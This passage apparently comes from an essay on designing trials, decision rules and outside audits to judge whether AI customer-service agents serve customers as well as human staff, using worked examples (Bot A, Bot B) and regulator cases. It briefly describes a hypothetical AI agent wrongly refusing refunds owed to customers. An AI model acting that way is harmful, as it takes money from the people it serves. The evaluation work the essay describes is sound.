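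Assessors should then check a random sample of cases from each group without knowing who handled them. They need to see the customer's account as well as the conversation, because an assessor who saw only what the AI agent could see might mark a correct human answer as unsupported. Stoianov and colleagues found that about a quarter of the factual claims in human staff's replies lacked full support in the sources available to the AI agent, and about half of those gaps concerned missing or incomplete customer records.

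AI judges could do some of the checking more cheaply. In T-Tech's tests, four AI judges agreed on which of two versions made fewer unsupported claims, but the measured rates of such claims depended on the judge and the instructions. AI judges are therefore more useful for comparing groups than for estimating how many customers lost money. People should check the cases that involve a refusal or a payment.

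The sample size depends on the harm the company wants to rule out. Suppose staff wrongly refuse money to 2% of customers. To have an 80% chance of showing that an equally accurate AI is no more than one percentage point worse, assessors would need to check about 2,400 cases in each group.

The trial should also last long enough to catch delayed failures. Eight days, the length of T-Tech's main trial, is too short to see whether a refund reached next month's bill. Two weeks of new cases and a month of follow-up would be better. Alibaba gave its AI to all workers the day after the experiment ended, and so lost its comparison group. A company could instead keep sending 5% of customers to staff for a year. With Bot A's figures, that would cost about 20 cents per customer overall and show whether the service was getting worse as products and customers changed.

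Before the trial starts, the company should name a few groups whose results it will report separately, such as disabled customers, people using a second language, those over 75, and those with unusual problems. The list has to be short because, with twenty groups, one will probably look worse off by chance. The company should also report the average cost for the worst-served tenth of customers. That average is $8.40 with Bot A, 40 cents more than the staffed average, and $44.00 with Bot B.

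### A decision rule

An AI service is better for its users than the staffed service if the trial shows all of the following:

1. The average customer cost is lower than with staff, before counting any price cut, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is below zero.
2. The share of customers who don't get money the company owes them is at most one percentage point higher than with staff, after allowing for the margin of error.
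3. None of the groups named in advance has a higher average cost than with staff, unless its members can go straight to a person.

Bot A meets the first two conditions, while Bot B fails both. The 40 Bot A customers who had to come back each paid $1.60 more than they would have with staff, so the company should check whether they belong to one of the named groups.

If the company's costs fall but the first condition fails, the service is only cheaper to run. It can still be a reasonable choice if customers get enough of the saving. Bot B's customers would need $6.50 each, or 74% of the company's $8.80 gain. If they make a hundred purchases for every problem, a price cut of 6.5 cents a purchase would provide that. But the cut would be spread across all customers, while most of the loss falls on the 150 people who never got their refunds. This is why the second condition is separate. A company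 should pay refunds to the people it owes, and use price cuts only to make up for lost time.

If the AI meets the first condition but fails the third, the company should launch it with a direct route to staff for the groups that did worse. The free-choice group may well have the lowest cost of the three, because customers often know whether their problem is unusual. If so, the company should keep both services.

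The rule is stricter than Tannenbaum's, which let the AI do up to 10% worse than human staff because a website's owner would accept a modest shortfall if the agent cost a small fraction as much. That makes sense for a company weighing its sales against its costs, but customers have no reason to accept worse service to save the company money unless they get a share of the saving.

### Objections to the measures

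Published estimates of the value of time address the first objection, that nobody knows what a minute is worth. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a US Department of Transportation presentation for grant applicants, uses $21.80 an hour. The department's guidance (USDOT, 2024) doubles the personal travel rate for waiting, and California's transport department uses a lower rate (Caltrans, 2026). In *The Value of Time in the United States*, Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020) estimated about $19 an hour from field experiments with the ride-hailing company Lyft. Prices have risen by about a quarter since then, so that estimate would now be roughly $24 an hour, or 40 cents a minute.

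The table's last column shows how many $40 refunds Bot A's customers would have to lose to offset the 12.2 minutes each saves on average.

| Value of time | Per hour | Per minute | Lost refunds per 1,000 customers that would cancel Bot A's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltrans | $16.45 | 27 cents | 84 |
| Goldszmidt and colleagues | $19.00 | 32 cents | 97 |
| USDOT, personal travel | $21.80 | 36 cents | 111 |
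| The worked example | $24.00 | 40 cents | 122 |
| USDOT, waiting | $43.60 | 73 cents | 222 |

The value placed on customers' time matters when a service saves them time but loses them money. It doesn't affect the ranking in the worked example, because Bot A takes less time than staff and loses no refunds, while Bot B takes more time and loses refunds. A company should publish minutes and money separately so that readers can apply their own value of time.

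The value of time also varies with circumstances. UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money* reports that time was worth 50% more to Lyft users in rush hour than at quieter times, and 20% more in city centres than in suburbs. A company should still use one value for all its customers, because valuing time by income could justify longer queues for poorer people.

Privacy is a more serious concern, because the measures require a company to follow a customer across channels for weeks. For most of the measures, however, the company needs to keep only a case key, the times of each contact and the final payment, and it can delete the key once the follow-up ends. Assessors need more detail, but they rarely need to know who the customer is. T-Tech replaced names, contact details and customer identifiers with invented substitutes before sending conversations to outside AI models. A company may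 be unable to follow customers who contact it without logging in, so it should report how many there were.

Checking costs little for a large company. If an assessor spends six minutes on each case and costs $30 an hour, each check costs $3, and 4,800 checks cost $14,400. Bot A saves the company $4.06 a customer, so the savings on about 3,500 customers would pay for the checks. A business with a few hundred complaints a year can't run a trial of this size, but it could follow up every one after a month.

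Companies may also try to game the measures. Hiding the phone number, for example, would reduce repeat contact, but some of the people who couldn't get through would give up on valid claims, and that would show up in the fourth measure. A company could also make its free-choice share look higher by making staff slow to answer, but that would show up in its figures for the wait for a person. Under the Spanish law, a phone call counts as answered only if the caller can explain her problem and ask for a person, so a recorded greeting doesn't end the measured wait.

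Outside audits help, and Spain requires them. Each year, an accredited auditor must check that the company's error on every measure is no more than 5% of the true value. This limit is tight for a three-minute wait, allowing an error of nine seconds, but much looser for the 95% target. A company could report that it had met 95% of requests on time when the true figure was 90.5%, which means nearly twice as many customers waited too long as it reported.

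Human staff can also waste customers' time when a company pays them to. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined Virgin Media £28 million in July 2026 for making it hard to cancel contracts (Ofcom, 2026). Its investigation found that call centre staff had deliberately dropped calls, transferred customers needlessly and put them on hold for no reason, and that a commission scheme had rewarded this. Paying managers a bonus for a high automation rate creates a similar incentive to waste customers' time with software. Any bonus tied to service should instead depend on confirmed resolution.

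Finally, some customers dislike dealing with an AI, which may be why Taobao's AI got low ratings. Even if outcomes are the same, a company can use the random waits in the free-choice test to measure how much this dislike matters. If half of customers choose the AI only when the wait for a person is more than five minutes, then avoiding the AI is worth at least $2.00 to them at 40 cents a minute. The company can add that amount to the customer cost.

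Bot A saves customers 12.2 minutes on average, so it is still better for anyone who would not spend that much extra time to avoid it. Customers who dislike it more can choose staff if the company keeps that option.

### What outsiders can measure

A regulator, journalist or consumer group can learn a lot about a company's service without its records by contacting it with problems whose correct answers they already know. Which? did this with the online chats of British retailers. John Lewis's live chat was unavailable on six of nine attempts over a month. When it worked, the agent gave the tester the false impression that she had no rights against the shop over a fridge that failed after eight months.

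Nine attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often the chat was closed, since they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 93%. A hundred attempts, spread across days and hours, would narrow the margin to about ten points either way. Each time, testers could record how long the attempt took, what answer they got and how long they waited for a person. They could also buy and return real goods, which is the only way for them to check that a refund arrives.

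Complaints are a cheaper source of evidence. Ofcom publishes the number per 100,000 customers for each provider every quarter, which allows a fair comparison between large and small companies. But the Virgin Media case shows how much complaints can miss. SCL's *Ofcom fines Virgin Media £28 million* (2026) reports that Ofcom had received 1,881 complaints about cancelling. The company had probably mishandled millions of calls, which would mean fewer than one complaint for every thousand bad calls. A sudden rise in complaints is a good reason to investigate, but a low number is poor evidence that customers are content.

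Regulators can also demand records. The Ofcom decision includes an analysis of complaints alongside recordings of the calls they were about. The same method would be easier to apply to AI agents, because a chat leaves a transcript. A regulator could read the conversations behind 200 complaints and check whether the AI had refused something the company owed the customer.

Some useful figures are already public. Ofcom's *Comparing Customer Service* (2025) gives the average call wait for each named provider. In 2024, the average for broadband and landline customers ranged from 25 seconds at Vodafone to 7 minutes 9 seconds at KCOM. But the figures depend on what companies submit. EE, a large provider, resubmitted some of its data on faults in April 2026 after finding a discrepancy, and Ofcom expects to reissue the report.

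Spain's customer service law will require large companies to publish a yearly evaluation of their service, and its audit, on their websites. The law came into force on 28 December 2025 and gave companies twelve months to adapt, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Publication of the Customer Service Act* (2025), so results for 2027 should probably appear in 2028. Banks are exempt from the publication requirement, and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. The published measures will cover waiting times and deadlines, but not the total time customers spend or what happens to those who give up.

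Outsiders can measure price pass-through about as well as the company can, since prices are public. When a supermarket chain puts self-checkouts in some of its shops first, a journalist could compare the prices of the same fifty products in shops with and without them. This only works if the chain sets prices locally. If it charges the same prices everywhere, the journalist would have to compare it with rival chains, and the answer would be much less certain.

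People who give up without complaining are the hardest for outsiders to find. A consumer group could reach them by recruiting a few thousand households before any problem arises. Each household would keep a diary of every attempt to solve a problem, how long it took and what happened a month later. Volunteers may be more persistent than most people, so the diaries would probably understate how many give up. They would still provide an estimate of how much time and money customers lose at each large company, which nobody outside those companies knows now.

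A customer can also keep a record of her own case. Her phone shows how long each call lasted, and she can save the chat, ask for a reference number and check the next bill. She can't tell from this record whether the company treats other customers the same way, but she can use it as evidence if she has to complain, and a regulator can check it against the company's version.
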